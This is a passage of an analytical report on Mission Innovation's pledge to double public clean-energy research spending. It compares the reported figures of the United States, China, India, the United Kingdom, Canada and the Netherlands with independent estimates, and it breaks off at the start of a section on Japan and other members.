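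It is hard to say how much of this growth the pledge caused. Cunliff and Nguyen (2021), in *Energizing Innovation*, write that the pledge gave the appropriations committees an extra reason to spend. But Congress raised federal energy research funding in every year from 2011 to 2020 except 2015, so the increases had begun well before the pledge. The largest came after 2017, when the White House had stopped asking for them. Congress probably had its own reasons, including competition with China and the growing number of Republicans who preferred research to regulation as an answer to climate change.

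### Spending without an official figure

The Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement but did not leave Mission Innovation. ClearPath wrote in 2018 that the administration was still assessing its position in the group. The administration sent Deputy Energy Secretary Dan Brouillette to that year's ministerial meeting in Sweden, but put more effort into the Clean Energy Ministerial, a sister group that helps countries install clean technologies rather than invent them. It started new programmes there on nuclear power and carbon capture.

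The United States also stopped supplying figures, and its last return to the IEA covered 2015. The American entry in Mission Innovation's *Country Highlights* (2019) has no spending table. It describes awards and funding rounds, such as up to $130 million for solar research, about $98 million for advanced reactors and nearly $24 million for carbon capture. All the amounts in the entry add up to less than $500 million, even if none overlap, so readers could not tell from it whether the American budget was on course to double.

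The entry presents an "all of the above" energy strategy and defines clean energy to include nuclear power and "high-efficiency fossil fuels". Obama's portfolio had also included reactors and cleaner fossil fuels, but the examples changed to include a $39 million programme for oil and gas technology, part of which aimed to get more oil out of offshore wells.

There was no official total, so outsiders had to calculate their own. The Center on Global Energy Policy went through agency budgets and arrived at about $8.9 billion for fiscal 2020, including $7.0 billion for the Energy Department. It estimated the amounts for other agencies, because an agency such as the Defense Department does not keep a separate account for clean energy. The total was 39 percent above the baseline in cash terms, while a steady path to doubling would have reached $11.1 billion by then. To double on time, the United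 States would have needed to increase funding by 44 percent in the one remaining year. The summary in ITIF's *Energizing America* says the country remained "well short" of its commitment.

The comparison with the baseline is approximate. In 2020 ITIF put the Energy Department's energy research at $8 billion, $1 billion more than the figure in the book it had helped to write. The two figures probably differ mainly in how much basic science they count, and the gap equals two-fifths of the whole increase since 2016. Nobody outside the government can be sure that either total has the same scope as the White House's $6.4 billion baseline.

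Atkinson's table for ITIF shows American spending rising from $6,854 million in 2015 to $9,297 million in 2020, or 36 percent after inflation. He used data from the US Energy Information Administration to replace the missing IEA returns, and his notes cite its report on energy subsidies. If his 2015 figure comes from the last American return to the IEA, he is comparing two series that may not count the same programmes. The Center on Global Energy Policy's total shows lower real growth, about 28 percent since fiscal 2016 if prices rose 2 percent a year. Both increases are far short of doubling, and no plausible change of definition would close the gap.

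The increase was smaller still as a share of GDP. According to Atkinson, American spending rose from 0.038 percent in 2015 to 0.048 percent in 2020. When Congress created the Energy Department in the late 1970s, the department's energy research alone came to 0.14 percent. ITIF calculated that the same share would have given the department $32 billion in 2020.

### What the American share did to the collective target

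ClearPath gives the members' combined baseline as $14.8 billion, of which the American $6.4 billion is 43 percent. A member of that size largely decides whether a group can double its combined spending. If one member has a share *s* of the baseline and raises its spending by a fraction *g*, the others must multiply theirs by

(2 − *s*(1 + *g*)) / (1 − *s*)

for the total to double. With *s* at 0.43 and *g* at 0.36, the answer is about 2.5. In dollars, the United States goes from $6.4 billion to $8.7 billion, and the other members have to find the remaining $20.9 billion of a $29.6 billion target, starting from $8.4 billion. That requires growth of 20 percent a year for five years instead of 15. Had Congress held American spending flat, the others would have needed 2.8 times their baselines, and had it accepted Trump's cuts, more than that.

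No other member could have made up the difference alone. China had the next largest baseline, at $3.8 billion, and would have had to spend about $8.7 billion a year more than its own doubled target if the remaining members' spending had stayed flat. Even if every member except the United States had exactly doubled its spending, the total would have been $25.5 billion, 72 percent above the combined baseline.

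Other members also contributed to the shortfall. The Secretariat's last total excludes the United States, and the members it covers reported growth of about 60 percent. If that rate held for all members except the United States, their combined spending would have reached about $13.4 billion, and the whole group's about $22 billion. That would have left the group $7.5 billion short of doubling, with the American budget accounting for $4.1 billion of the gap, a little over half. Even if Congress had given Obama's successor the full $12.8 billion, the combined total would have been only about 77 percent above the baseline. The split between the United States and the rest is rough because these sums mix figures with and without inflation and rely on members' own reports.

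### New laws, then new cuts

Joe Biden, who took office in January 2021, proposed to quadruple the government's clean-energy research spending in four years, a much steeper increase than Obama had pledged. In his first budget request, he asked for 27 percent more for Energy Department research, but the department's regular budgets grew slowly. ITIF's *Further Energizing Innovation* (2022) reported that federal energy research spending was 39 percent higher in fiscal 2022 than in fiscal 2017. Most of that growth predates Biden, since Cunliff and Nguyen had already counted a 40 percent rise at the department by 2021. According to Clark and Normand, the bill that contains the department's budget grew by 12 percent in 2022, but it also funds waterways and nuclear weapons, so it is a poor measure of research spending.

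Congress passed the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act in 2021, and the CHIPS and Science Act and the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022. The infrastructure act and the Inflation Reduction Act added substantial amounts to the Energy Department's funds. *Quantifying Federal Investments in Advancing Energy Innovation* (O'Rear, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2025) finds that they slightly reversed a decline in federal energy innovation spending, relative to GDP, that had lasted since the late 1970s. The paper's measure includes deployment, meaning help for technologies that already work, which the Paris pledge did not cover.

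The effect on research alone is harder to see. In Atkinson's data, American spending was 1 percent lower in 2022 than in 2020 after inflation, and had fallen to 0.044 percent of GDP. Those figures probably exclude most of the new money, because the Inflation Reduction Act became law only weeks before fiscal 2022 ended and agencies take years to award funds for large projects. Even so, ITIF (2023) found that Biden's fiscal 2024 requests for many research programmes were below the path to $25 billion a year that ITIF and the Center on Global Energy Policy had recommended.

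Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his request for fiscal 2026 resembled those of his first term. He asked Congress to cut the renewables office's budget by about three-quarters, from $3.46 billion to $888 million. In January 2026 Congress again refused, but this time it did reduce the budget by about a tenth, to roughly $3.1 billion.

The administration also withdrew money that Congress had already provided. In May 2025 the Energy Department cancelled 24 awards worth $3.7 billion, most of them for carbon capture and cleaner factories, and in October it announced that it was ending 223 more projects, worth about $7.6 billion. Many of these were demonstration plants, factories or power-grid projects, so not all of this money counts as a cut to research. In Trump's first term, the yearly appropriation was a fair guide to what the department would spend. After 2025, an outsider checking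 an American pledge would also have to track which awards the department later withdrew.

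## China and India: large increases that outsiders could not check

China reported that its clean-energy research spending rose by 68 percent in the first three years of the pledge, the largest increase in absolute terms of any member that supplied figures. India, whose baseline was about one-fiftieth of China's, reported a rise of roughly 50 percent. Neither country was an IEA member during the first phase, so outsiders had no standard data to check these figures against. Researchers who reconstructed the spending from other sources found that government budgets cannot account for much of China's total, and that India's total covers only a small part of its government's energy research.

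### China's figures by category

China declared a baseline of 25 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion) for 2015 and a target of 50 billion yuan for 2020, according to its entry in Mission Innovation's *Plans and Priorities*. The table shows the figures China had submitted by 2019, in billions of yuan. China labelled the years only as first, second and third, which should mean 2016 to 2018, since the baseline year was 2015.

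| Category | 2015 (baseline) | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | Share of the increase since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 9.14 | 10.10 | 14.00 | 16.80 | 45% |
| Renewables | 5.28 | 4.60 | 8.10 | 9.72 | 26% |
| Research across several fields | 3.12 | 3.39 | 4.19 | 5.03 | 11% |
| Nuclear | 3.64 | 3.50 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 7% |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 4% |
| Other power and storage | 3.18 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.84 | 4% |
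| Energy efficiency | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 3% |
| Total | 25.00 | 25.50 | 35.00 | 42.00 | 100% |

China's spending barely changed in 2016, then rose by 37 percent in 2017. A steady doubling would have required about 38 billion yuan by 2018, so on these figures China was ahead of schedule.

China's 2018 figures are probably estimates. Spending in each of the seven research fields is 20 percent above its 2017 level, allowing for rounding. All seven are very unlikely to have grown at the same rate, so officials probably multiplied the 2017 figures by 1.2. Italy marked its latest figures as estimates in the same report, but China's entry has no such note. The 2017 figures are the last from China that look like a real count. Spending that year was 40 percent above the baseline, and coal accounted for almost half of the increase.

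A later figure also casts doubt on the 42 billion yuan. In March 2021 Mission Innovation's Secretariat credited China with about $2 billion, almost 40 percent of the group's increase. But China's 2019 submission had already shown an increase of $2.6 billion. Exchange rates cannot explain the drop. An increase of 17 billion yuan would be worth only $2 billion at 8.5 yuan to the dollar, and the yuan was never that weak in those years. China must have either revised its figures down or spent less. At actual exchange rates, an increase of $2 billion implies spending of 38 or 39 billion yuan, roughly 55 percent above the baseline.

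Readers could trace very little of China's reported spending to particular programmes. China's entry in Mission Innovation's 2019 *Country Highlights* gives amounts for only two: 1.5 billion yuan for 120 smart-grid projects between 2016 and 2018, and 0.5 billion yuan for 31 renewable and hydrogen projects in 2018. Together they make up about 2 percent of the 102.5 billion yuan that China reported for those three years.

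### Whether coal research counts

Most members' tables have a row for carbon capture and storage, but China's has one for "cleaner fossil fuels". The detailed annex puts all the money in that row under coal and none under carbon capture. Some of it may have gone to capture, since China's definition of clean energy includes carbon capture and a zero in the annex can mean that a member gave no figure. The definition also covers the "safe, clean and efficient development and utilization of coal", which is broad enough to include mining. Zhang, Gallagher and colleagues (2021), in *From fossil to low carbon*, explain that China's idea of clean coal includes highly efficient coal-fired power plants and gasification, which turns coal into a gas that can be burned or made into chemicals.

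China had a reasonable case for counting this research. Coal supplied 64 percent of its electricity in 2019, and a plant that gets more power from each tonne emits less carbon dioxide for the same output. The pledge also let each member define clean energy for itself. Canada counted some oil and gas research, and India's list of research areas includes clean coal.

The argument against counting research on efficient coal plants without carbon capture as clean energy is that these plants still emit far more than wind farms or nuclear reactors and may run for decades. Like the IEA and ITIF, Zhang and colleagues exclude this research from clean energy. They attribute part of China's emphasis on clean coal to large state-owned coal and power companies that have an interest in keeping coal in use.

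Excluding coal changes China's progress towards doubling only slightly, because coal is in the baseline as well as the later figures. The increase to 2018 is 59 percent without coal, instead of 68 percent. Coal has a larger effect on the group's total, because Chinese coal research grew by about $1.2 billion a year, a quarter of the increase that members reported in 2019. That reported increase therefore includes money for coal plants as well as low-carbon technology.

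### Research by state-owned companies

China's target used the pledge's phrase "state-directed", so its figures can include research by state-owned companies. The figures do not show how much of the funding came from ministries and how much from companies.

State-owned companies usually do research in their own laboratories and pay for it from their own revenue. The IEA's discussion paper on India, *Clean energy transitions*, describes several of these companies. Bharat Heavy Electricals, which makes power-plant equipment, runs 12 research institutes and spent 7.9 billion rupees on research, development and demonstration in 2016–17, over 2.5 percent of its turnover. The Oil and Natural Gas Corporation spent 5.9 billion rupees the following year, and its energy centre studies hydrogen, geothermal and solar power as well as fossil fuels. Indian Oil splits the cost of a biofuels laboratory equally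 with the government's Department of Biotechnology.

It is hard to tell which of this work a government directed and which the company would have done anyway. A more efficient boiler reduces emissions, but it also helps Bharat Heavy Electricals sell boilers. Indian Oil works on lubricants as well as synthetic fuels, and a single research budget can cover both. Zhang and colleagues add that companies often report their own research spending without an outside check, and may overstate it if their government is pressing them to spend more. A pledge to double spending could create that pressure. Nobody has shown that Chinese companies inflated their figures, but nobody could detect this from the published totals.

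Zhang and colleagues found that state-owned companies in Brazil, Russia, India, Mexico, China and South Africa spent about $17 billion on energy research in 2015. Chinese companies spent $11.8 billion of that. Including this company spending makes China the world's largest public funder of energy research.

### Rebuilding the Chinese figures

Zhang and colleagues took most of their data on Chinese government spending from the country's statistical yearbook on science and technology. They used Bloomberg New Energy Finance for renewables and a separate yearbook of industrial enterprises for state-owned companies. Their Chinese figures leave out demonstration projects. They converted all amounts to 2018 dollars at purchasing power parity, which makes Chinese amounts much larger than market exchange rates do, sometimes nearly twice as large.

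The table compares their estimate of government spending with the figures China reported, which the Secretariat converted at market exchange rates. The figures in the first column would be higher if both columns were on the same basis.

| Field, 2018 | China's own return ($ million, market rates) | Government only, Zhang and colleagues ($ million, purchasing power parity) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal and other fossil fuels | 2,539 | 234 |
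| Nuclear | 726 | 86 |
| Renewables | 1,469 | 1,866 |
| Other power and storage | 580 | 614 |
| Energy efficiency | 147 | 231 |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | 127 | 0.4 |
| Cross-cutting or unallocated | 760 | 1,888 |
| Total | 6,348 | 4,919 |

The two sources are fairly close on renewables, storage and efficiency. On fossil fuels, China's figure is about eleven times the researchers' figure, and converting both figures the same way would widen the gap. Even if all of the government's unallocated money had gone to coal, government spending would come to $2.1 billion, less than the $2.5 billion China reported. Most of the difference is probably research by state-owned companies, which spent $5.1 billion on fossil fuels in 2015. Demonstration plants may account for some of it. The gap for nuclear research is similar.

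The government's main research programme also gave coal a smaller share of funding than the return reports. Zhang and colleagues list seven energy-related parts of the National Key R&D Program, totalling about $2.6 billion over five years. Electric and other new energy vehicles received $720 million, and renewables and hydrogen $291 million. Clean coal shared $360 million with energy-saving technology, so it received at most 14 percent of the total, compared with coal's 40 percent in the return.

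However, China must have counted only part of what its companies spent, because the $11.8 billion for 2015 is about three times its declared baseline for that year, and still well above it after allowing for purchasing power. China did not explain in its return how it chose which company research to include. The reported rise from 25 billion to 42 billion yuan could therefore mean that companies did more research or that officials counted more of what companies were already doing, and the return alone is not enough to tell which.

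Zhang and colleagues found that the Chinese government's spending on clean-energy research, excluding state-owned companies and coal, grew steadily after the country joined Mission Innovation. This confirms that spending rose, as China reported. They could not determine by how much, because they could not assign 38 percent of government spending in 2018 to a technology. This unassigned money includes funding for work on petroleum, coking and electrical machinery, as well as basic research at universities. They call the available data on energy research "maddeningly partial, opaque, and haphazard".

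The IEA's estimates also point to a large share for fossil fuels. The agency put the world's public spending on energy research at $28.7 billion in 2018, of which its member countries spent about $18.3 billion. The remaining $10.4 billion was probably mostly Chinese, and 43 percent of it went to technologies outside the low-carbon category, compared with only about 5 percent of the members' money.

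### India's narrower count

India's baseline was 4.7 billion rupees, or $72 million, in its 2014–15 financial year. It aimed for 9.67 billion rupees, or $145 million, by 2019–20, slightly more than double, according to Mission Innovation. It then reported $57.8 million, $83.7 million and $109.1 million for the next three years.

India's reported spending rose 52 percent from the $72 million baseline by 2017–18, or probably nearer 60 percent in rupees, because the currency had lost value against the dollar. *Country Highlights* prints those three figures without the baseline, so the increase appears to be 89 percent, measured from $57.8 million, which was about a fifth below the baseline. A steady doubling would have reached $109 million in 2017–18, almost exactly what India reported. The IEA also judged India's growth consistent with its target.

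India left out permanent scientists' pay and part of the overheads, so its reported total is too low, but its growth may look too high. Suppose a laboratory spends 50 on projects and 50 on permanent staff. If it doubles its project spending and spends the same on permanent staff, India's method shows a 100 percent increase, although total spending has risen by only 50 percent.

The return also seems to leave out India's largest field of energy research. India's list of research areas in Mission Innovation's *Plans and Priorities* includes efficiency, renewables, hydrogen, storage, cleaner fossil fuels and carbon capture, but not nuclear power. Zhang and colleagues estimated from ministry budgets that the Indian government allocated $2.9 billion to energy research in 2018, at purchasing power parity, and that 87 percent of it was nuclear. They caution that the nuclear figure probably includes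 some of the atomic programme's administrative costs.

Zhang and colleagues estimate India's clean-energy spending, covering renewables, power and storage, at about $79 million, while India's own return is worth $356 million on the same basis. Missing data probably explain most of this gap. The researchers had no consistent figures for the Department of Biotechnology's biofuels research or for a large network of government laboratories. The department coordinates India's part in Mission Innovation and supports several bioenergy centres, so its spending is likely to be prominent in the return.

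Most research by state-owned companies must be missing from India's figures. Bharat Heavy Electricals alone spent more on research in 2016–17 than India's entire baseline, though not all of that research was on clean energy. India's plans mention research institutes funded by public-sector companies, but the totals are too small to include much of their work. China and India had signed the same clause on state-directed spending, but China evidently counted far more under it.

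### What India's work with the IEA produced

India's science ministry signed an agreement with the IEA on clean-energy innovation. The two held a one-day meeting and worked on a common template for recording public and private research spending. *Country Highlights* describes the template as developed in one place and as still in preparation in another.

The cooperation also gave the IEA material for a guide to the ministries, laboratories and state-owned companies that fund energy research in India. The agency estimated that the government spent $653 million in total in 2018, spread over nearly a dozen ministries. That is about six times what India reported to Mission Innovation, which shows how little of this spending the pledge covered. But the estimate is a single total that includes nuclear power, oil and gas, so outsiders cannot use it to confirm that India's clean-energy spending grew.

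The IEA's estimate for India also differs from Zhang and colleagues' estimate. The IEA's $653 million becomes about $2.1 billion when converted to purchasing power parity at the rate implied by Zhang and colleagues' figures for India's return, compared with their $2.9 billion. The difference is more than twice the return that outsiders would be trying to check.

### After the target year

The Secretariat's March 2021 list of members that had already doubled their spending includes neither China nor India. The list may be incomplete, since it introduces the names with "include", but the Secretariat would have had good reason to mention China, the largest contributor to the increase. As of August 2026, the text of Mission Innovation's pages on the two countries gave their baselines and targets (50 billion yuan for China) but did not say whether either country had reached its target. *Country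 Highlights* and the IEA's paper cover India only up to 2017–18, when its reported spending was about three-quarters of the target.

In the abstract of *Analysis of Clean Energy Development in China on Mission Innovation*, Zhang, Lv and Xu write that China's spending "increased" to 50 billion yuan by 2020. They are probably restating the plan rather than reporting a result, because both the amount and the wording closely match the target that China had declared in advance.

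ITIF complained in 2023 that Mission Innovation neither provides nor cites sources for the spending it reports. In 2021, the Secretariat had pointed out that several members, which it did not name, had shared research funding data in an international initiative for the first time because of the pledge. The published data for China and India included a total for each country but not the list of programmes and companies that outsiders would have needed to check it.

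## The United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands: new money tied to the pledge

The United Kingdom, Canada and the Netherlands all told Mission Innovation that they had doubled their spending from the baseline. In ITIF's table, based on IEA data, British spending did double, but Canadian and Dutch spending rose by only a little over half. All three countries report to the IEA and publish their budget decisions, so outsiders can trace much of the money, unlike in China or India. The British and Dutch governments had planned much of their increases before they joined, or provided the money for other reasons. Canada offers the best evidence that the pledge itself brought in new money.

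The table shows what the three governments reported, in millions of their own currencies. The British and Dutch amounts for the first three years are converted back from the dollar figures in *Country Highlights*.

| Member | Baseline | First year | Second year | Third year | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £200m (average for 2013–15) | £349m | £461m | £510m | £533m |
| Canada | C$387m (2014–15) | C$479m | C$438m | C$539m | C$787m |
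| Netherlands | €100m (average for 2013–15) | €142m | €163m | €205m | |

### The United Kingdom

According to the plan Britain gave Mission Innovation, its baseline covered work from applied research to demonstration but excluded spending by the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The target was more than £400 million in 2020–21. Up to £100 million of that was for projects addressing the energy needs of developing countries, so those projects could account for half of the promised increase.

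The first money came from the UK's Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for the coming years. On 25 November 2015, five days before Mission Innovation began, the government announced that it would double the energy department's innovation programme to £500 million over five years. It gave the security of energy supply as one reason.

The government described the link between its budget and the pledge in two ways. *UK joins new international clean energy initiative*, its press release for the Paris launch, presents the plans for the pledge as building on the previous week's Spending Review, which implies that the doubling came first. But a minister told Parliament that the Spending Review plans were themselves "part of Mission Innovation", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Energy Research*. Bourne likewise said in *Lord Bourne's speech on investing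 in green innovation* that the department was doubling its budget as part of the Paris commitment. Both accounts could be true, because leaders had been discussing the initiative since at least September, and the Treasury may have settled the budget knowing that the prime minister would soon need something to announce.

The programme was too small to double British spending by itself, since doubling it added about £50 million a year, a quarter of the £200 million that the pledge required. More than a third of the programme's money went to nuclear power, which the Treasury had its own reasons to support. World Nuclear News' *UK sets aside funds for 'ambitious' nuclear research and development program* reported that the department's settlement included at least £250 million over five years to revive British nuclear expertise. According to Mission Innovation's *Highlights in 2019*, the final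 programme of £505 million included £180 million for nuclear fission, £100 million for industry and carbon capture, £90 million for buildings, £70 million for smart energy systems and £15 million for renewables.

The rest of the growth came from other parts of government. Britain expected to invest more than £3 billion in low-carbon innovation between 2016 and 2021, six times the department's programme and half a billion more than it had planned in 2017. Energy efficiency accounted for three-quarters of the increase between the first and third years of Britain's reported figures, while spending on renewables research fell by a quarter. The IEA counts electric vehicles and their batteries as energy efficiency, so the increase probably includes much of the Faraday Battery Challenge. According to Mission Innovation, that programme paid for a £78 million research institute and an £80 million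 centre to help companies learn to manufacture batteries. It was part of an industrial strategy to strengthen British manufacturing, and the government would probably have wanted it even without the pledge.

#### Whether the British figures compare like with like

Britain's baseline covered only programmes aimed at its chosen priorities and excluded basic research. Its later figures, according to its own note, draw on all the spending it reports to the IEA. Reported spending rose by 74 percent between the baseline and the first year, then by 53 percent in total over the next three years. A first-year jump is what we would expect if officials widened the scope after the baseline.

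One way to test the doubling is to subtract the research that officials were most likely to have added to the count. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, spent about £140 million on basic and applied energy research in 2018–19. If the later figures included all of this and the baseline none, subtracting it from the £533 million for 2019–20 leaves £393 million, 97 percent above the baseline with a year still to go. This overcorrects for basic research, because part of the council's money was for applied work that belonged in the baseline, but it does not correct for other programmes that officials may have added.

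As a broader check, Atkinson's figures come to roughly £370 million for 2015 and £900 million for 2020 when converted to pounds at purchasing power parity, with later inflation taken out. The declared baseline was therefore a little over half of what Britain spent under the IEA's definition. The later return, £533 million, is about 60 percent of the IEA total. It would be close to that total if officials had moved from a partial count to the full one. The years do not match exactly, but the scope seems to have widened only slightly, despite what the note suggests.

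Britain's own figures show an increase of 167 percent, or about 140 percent if prices rose by 2 percent a year. Atkinson, using one classification throughout, finds an increase of 113 percent after inflation. A somewhat wider scope in the later British figures could explain the remaining difference. Britain is the only member whose spending doubled by both measures.

#### A low starting point

Britain also had less to double than most. It spent 0.022 percent of GDP in 2015, ranking 16th of the 20 countries and blocs in Atkinson's table. France was spending 0.085 percent, so doubling would have cost France almost four times as much relative to the size of its economy. By 2020 Britain had reached 0.049 percent, slightly more than the United States but just below the table's average of 0.051 percent. France, which had raised its spending by only 10 percent, was at 0.094 percent.

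These shares are probably all a little too high. Atkinson gives the spending in 2022 prices, but the American shares imply a 2015 GDP of $18.2 trillion, which is in 2015 prices. Correcting this would lower the British share without changing how fast it grew.

### Canada

Jim Carr, the natural resources minister, announced Canada's target at the San Francisco meeting in June 2016. The government's press release is titled *Canada Doubles Government Investment in Clean Energy Research and Development* (2016), but in the text the government promises only that Canada "will seek to double" this investment from C$387 million to C$775 million by 2020.

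Canada's scope was much wider than Britain's. According to its plan on Mission Innovation's website, Canada counted everything the federal government reported in the IEA's yearly survey except two categories of nuclear research. Natural Resources Canada, the ministry in charge, also sent more than 25 federal bodies a separate survey about the pledge, asking about their past and planned spending. Because the baseline left out so little, officials had few existing programmes to add to the count later.

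The first increase cannot have come from the pledge. Canada's financial year runs from April to March, so eight months of 2015–16, the first year after the baseline, had passed when governments met in Paris. Spending that year was C$92 million above the baseline, almost a quarter of the total rise to 2019–20. More than half of this early growth was in nuclear research. Spending then fell in 2016–17, and in 2017–18 it was C$539 million, below the C$587 million or so that a steady doubling would have required by then.

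#### Two budgets

Justin Trudeau's government, which had taken office just before the Paris conference, set aside over C$130 million in new money across five years for research, development and demonstration of clean technology in its first budget (Government of Canada, 2016). That is about C$26 million a year, compared with the C$388 million a year that Canada had to add to keep its pledge.

Budget 2017 was much larger, and in it the government tied the money directly to Mission Innovation. The budget document repeats the C$387 million baseline, acknowledges the commitment to double it by 2020 and presents the new clean-technology measures as a way to help meet it. Three of those measures mattered most for research:

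| Measure in Budget 2017 | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| New capital for a fund run by Sustainable Development Technology Canada, which supports companies developing and demonstrating clean technology | C$400m over five years | C$80m |
| Research, demonstration and adoption of clean technology in natural resource industries | C$200m over four years | C$50m |
| Clean-energy research, from 2018–19 | C$229m over four years | C$57m |

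The first two amounts are in the Government of Canada's *Budget 2017 Measures to Support Clean Technology* (2017). The third is from the Smart Prosperity Institute (2017), a research centre at the University of Ottawa, which describes that amount as part of the Mission Innovation commitment.

Together they come to about C$187 million a year. Canada needed an extra C$337 million a year over its 2016–17 level to reach the target, so these measures could supply at most a little over half of the increase. Their actual contribution was probably smaller. The C$400 million replenished an existing fund, so part of it may have replaced money the fund was already spending, and the fund also supports projects on clean air, water and soil. Prize competitions and programmes for smart grids, efficient buildings, remote communities and vehicle charging added roughly C$50 million a year. Other federal bodies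 must have provided much of the rest. In 2018, for example, the government promised nearly C$1.2 billion over five years to the agencies that fund university research, though only some of this went to energy.

Officials gave the pledge as one reason among others. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the ministry's deputy minister explained a C$145.5 million increase in its budget, almost C$100 million of it for clean-energy research and demonstration. She first attributed the increase to the Pan-Canadian Framework, the national climate plan that Trudeau had agreed with provinces and territories in December 2016, and then said that it also reflected the commitment to double. A government with an ambitious climate plan would have spent more on clean technology anyway. The pledge probably influenced how much of that money went to research, because the ministry now had a target and a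 survey showing how far it was from meeting it.

Canada reported C$786.8 million for 2019–20, the final year, according to its page in Mission Innovation's *Investments*. This was 1.5 percent above the target. Such a small margin suggests that officials were working towards the target, whether by finding more money or by searching harder for spending that counted.

#### Why the IEA-based figure is lower

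Atkinson found that Canadian spending rose by 56 percent between 2015 and 2020, although Canada reported a doubling on a scope close to the IEA's. The starting year can explain most of the difference. If Atkinson's 2015 figure covers the financial year 2015–16, it already includes the early rise. From that year to 2019–20, Canada's own figures grew by 64 percent, or about 52 percent after inflation, assuming a rate of 2 percent a year. That is close to Atkinson's 56 percent.

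Canada also counted fossil-fuel research, which the IEA's low-carbon total leaves out. This has little effect on the growth rate, because fossil fuels and carbon capture together made up about a quarter of the Canadian total both at the baseline and three years later. Canada therefore doubled its spending from the year it chose, but that year came before an increase the previous government had budgeted for. With a baseline one year later, Canada would have needed to spend C$958 million to claim a doubling.

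### The Netherlands

The Dutch government joined in 2016 with a plan that required no new money. In 2013 it had signed an Energy Agreement with companies, research bodies, local governments and campaign groups, and promised more funding for demonstration projects. According to the plan, published by Mission Innovation, the resulting commitments average €237 million a year from 2016 to 2020, compared with €100 million a year from 2013 to 2015. The plan describes this as a doubling "on the basis of existing commitments". It also cites the Energy Agreement as the reason for using 2013 to 2015 as the baseline, a period before most of the additional funding arrived.

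Spending grew more slowly than the plan assumed. The Netherlands reported €142 million in the first year and €163 million in the second, far below €237 million. Almost nine-tenths of the first-year increase went to energy efficiency, where spending tripled and then stayed level. Spending on renewables research was slightly lower in the third year than at the baseline.

In 2018 money became available from a new fund of €300 million a year, which the Dutch cabinet had set aside for climate policy, with a focus on pilot and demonstration projects, to help cut emissions by 49 percent by 2030. The Dutch return credits this fund with completing the doubling, and Mission Innovation's *Impact Report* (2019) repeated the claim that the country had doubled its spending, to about €205 million. But research and innovation received only €36.4 million of the fund in 2018, about an eighth of the total,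 and €91.5 million in 2019. Without the €36.4 million, Dutch spending in 2018 would have been about €169 million, 69 percent above the baseline, so the fund did take the country past its target.

The Dutch page in Mission Innovation's *Investments* later gave the original funding as €112 million rather than €100 million, which raised the target to €224 million. The page still states that funding more than doubled in the third year, but the figure reported for 2018 was €205 million. The page can be right about both the original funding and the doubling only if the government later revised the 2018 figure upwards. That is possible, since the government had marked the figure as provisional and had left out some grants not yet legally committed.

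Atkinson's 54 percent results largely from the size of the baseline. Converted to euros and with later inflation removed, his figures put Dutch spending on the IEA's definition at roughly €170 million in 2015 and €290 million in 2020. The increase of about €120 million is close to the €105 million the government reported by 2018. An increase of this size doubles a baseline of €100 million but adds only about 70 percent in cash terms to a budget of €170 million.

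### What each government credited to the pledge

Mission Innovation asked its members each year to describe activity that the initiative had "triggered". In *Highlights in 2020*, Canada named the measures in Budget 2017, while the United Kingdom described an £11 million competition, run jointly with Canada, to design smart energy systems. The Netherlands, in its entry, mentioned a planned contribution of €3.5 million to an Indian proposal for joint research on aviation fuel, and credited the pledge only with the project's international side.

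The British and Dutch examples are modest, which is informative because governments writing for Mission Innovation's own website had reason to overstate its influence. However, the heading may have led officials to think of joint projects rather than budgets. The examples also fit the budget record. The Dutch government had stated in its plan that the doubling rested on earlier commitments, and Britain had announced its first increase before the launch.

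A promise to spend money already planned can still have some effect, because it makes cutting the plans more embarrassing. The Dutch case gives this some support, since the government had a public target to measure the shortfall against when the Energy Agreement's money arrived more slowly than expected. But the documents tie the climate fund to the national emissions target, and nothing in them shows that ministers created or enlarged it to rescue the pledge.

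### The three budgets after 2020

Atkinson's tables follow spending for two more years. The amounts are in millions of dollars, at 2022 prices and purchasing power parities.

| Member | 2015 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | Change from 2015 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 652 | 1,390 | 1,593 | 1,527 | +134% |
| Canada | 583 | 907 | 974 | 1,017 | +74% |
| Netherlands | 265 | 409 | 563 | 365 | +38% |

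Britain kept its higher level of spending. The government replaced the energy department's £505 million programme with a £1 billion Net Zero Innovation Portfolio for 2021 to 2025, according to the British page in Mission Innovation's *Investments*. The new programme was also shorter, so the yearly budget rose from about £100 million to £250 million. Total British spending grew by only 10 percent between 2020 and 2022 and fell slightly as a share of GDP. Britain also promised £1 billion of aid money over five years from April 2021 for research on clean energy in developing countries.

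Canadian spending rose each year but had not doubled from its 2015 level by 2022. The government made its largest new commitments, C$8 billion promised in two stages, to the Net Zero Accelerator, a fund meant to cut emissions at large industrial plants and expand clean technology rather than to support research. The 2021 budget gave Natural Resources Canada C$319 million over seven years, or about C$46 million a year, for research and demonstration in carbon capture.

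The Dutch budget was the least stable. The government promised to keep spending above €224 million a year, but warned that a new cabinet could change the budgets. In 2021 it enlarged two grant programmes, one from €65 million to €107 million and the other from €86 million to €108 million, because applicants had asked for far more than was available. These additions probably contributed to that year's peak in spending. Spending then fell by 35 percent in 2022, to roughly €280 million, which was still above the promised minimum but below the 2020 level after adjusting for inflation.

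## Japan, Norway, Chile and Finland: growth in their own returns, little or none in IEA figures

Mission Innovation lists Japan, Norway and Chile among the members that doubled their spending, and Finland reported 69 percent growth in three years. In Atkinson's table, Japan's clean-energy research budget grew by 15 percent between 2015 and 2020, Norway's hardly changed, and Chile's and Finland's fell sharply. There are similar gaps in the figures for South Korea and Australia.

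The table compares the returns the six members had submitted by 2019 with Atkinson's figures. The returns are in cash terms and run to the third year after the baseline, or the second year for Australia. The yen and kroner amounts after the baseline are converted back from dollars. Atkinson's amounts are in millions of dollars, at 2022 prices and purchasing power parities.

| Member | Own baseline | Latest own return | Change | Atkinson, 2015 | Atkinson, 2020 | Change |
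|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥45.0bn | ¥75.6bn | +68% | 2,874 | 3,311 | +15% |
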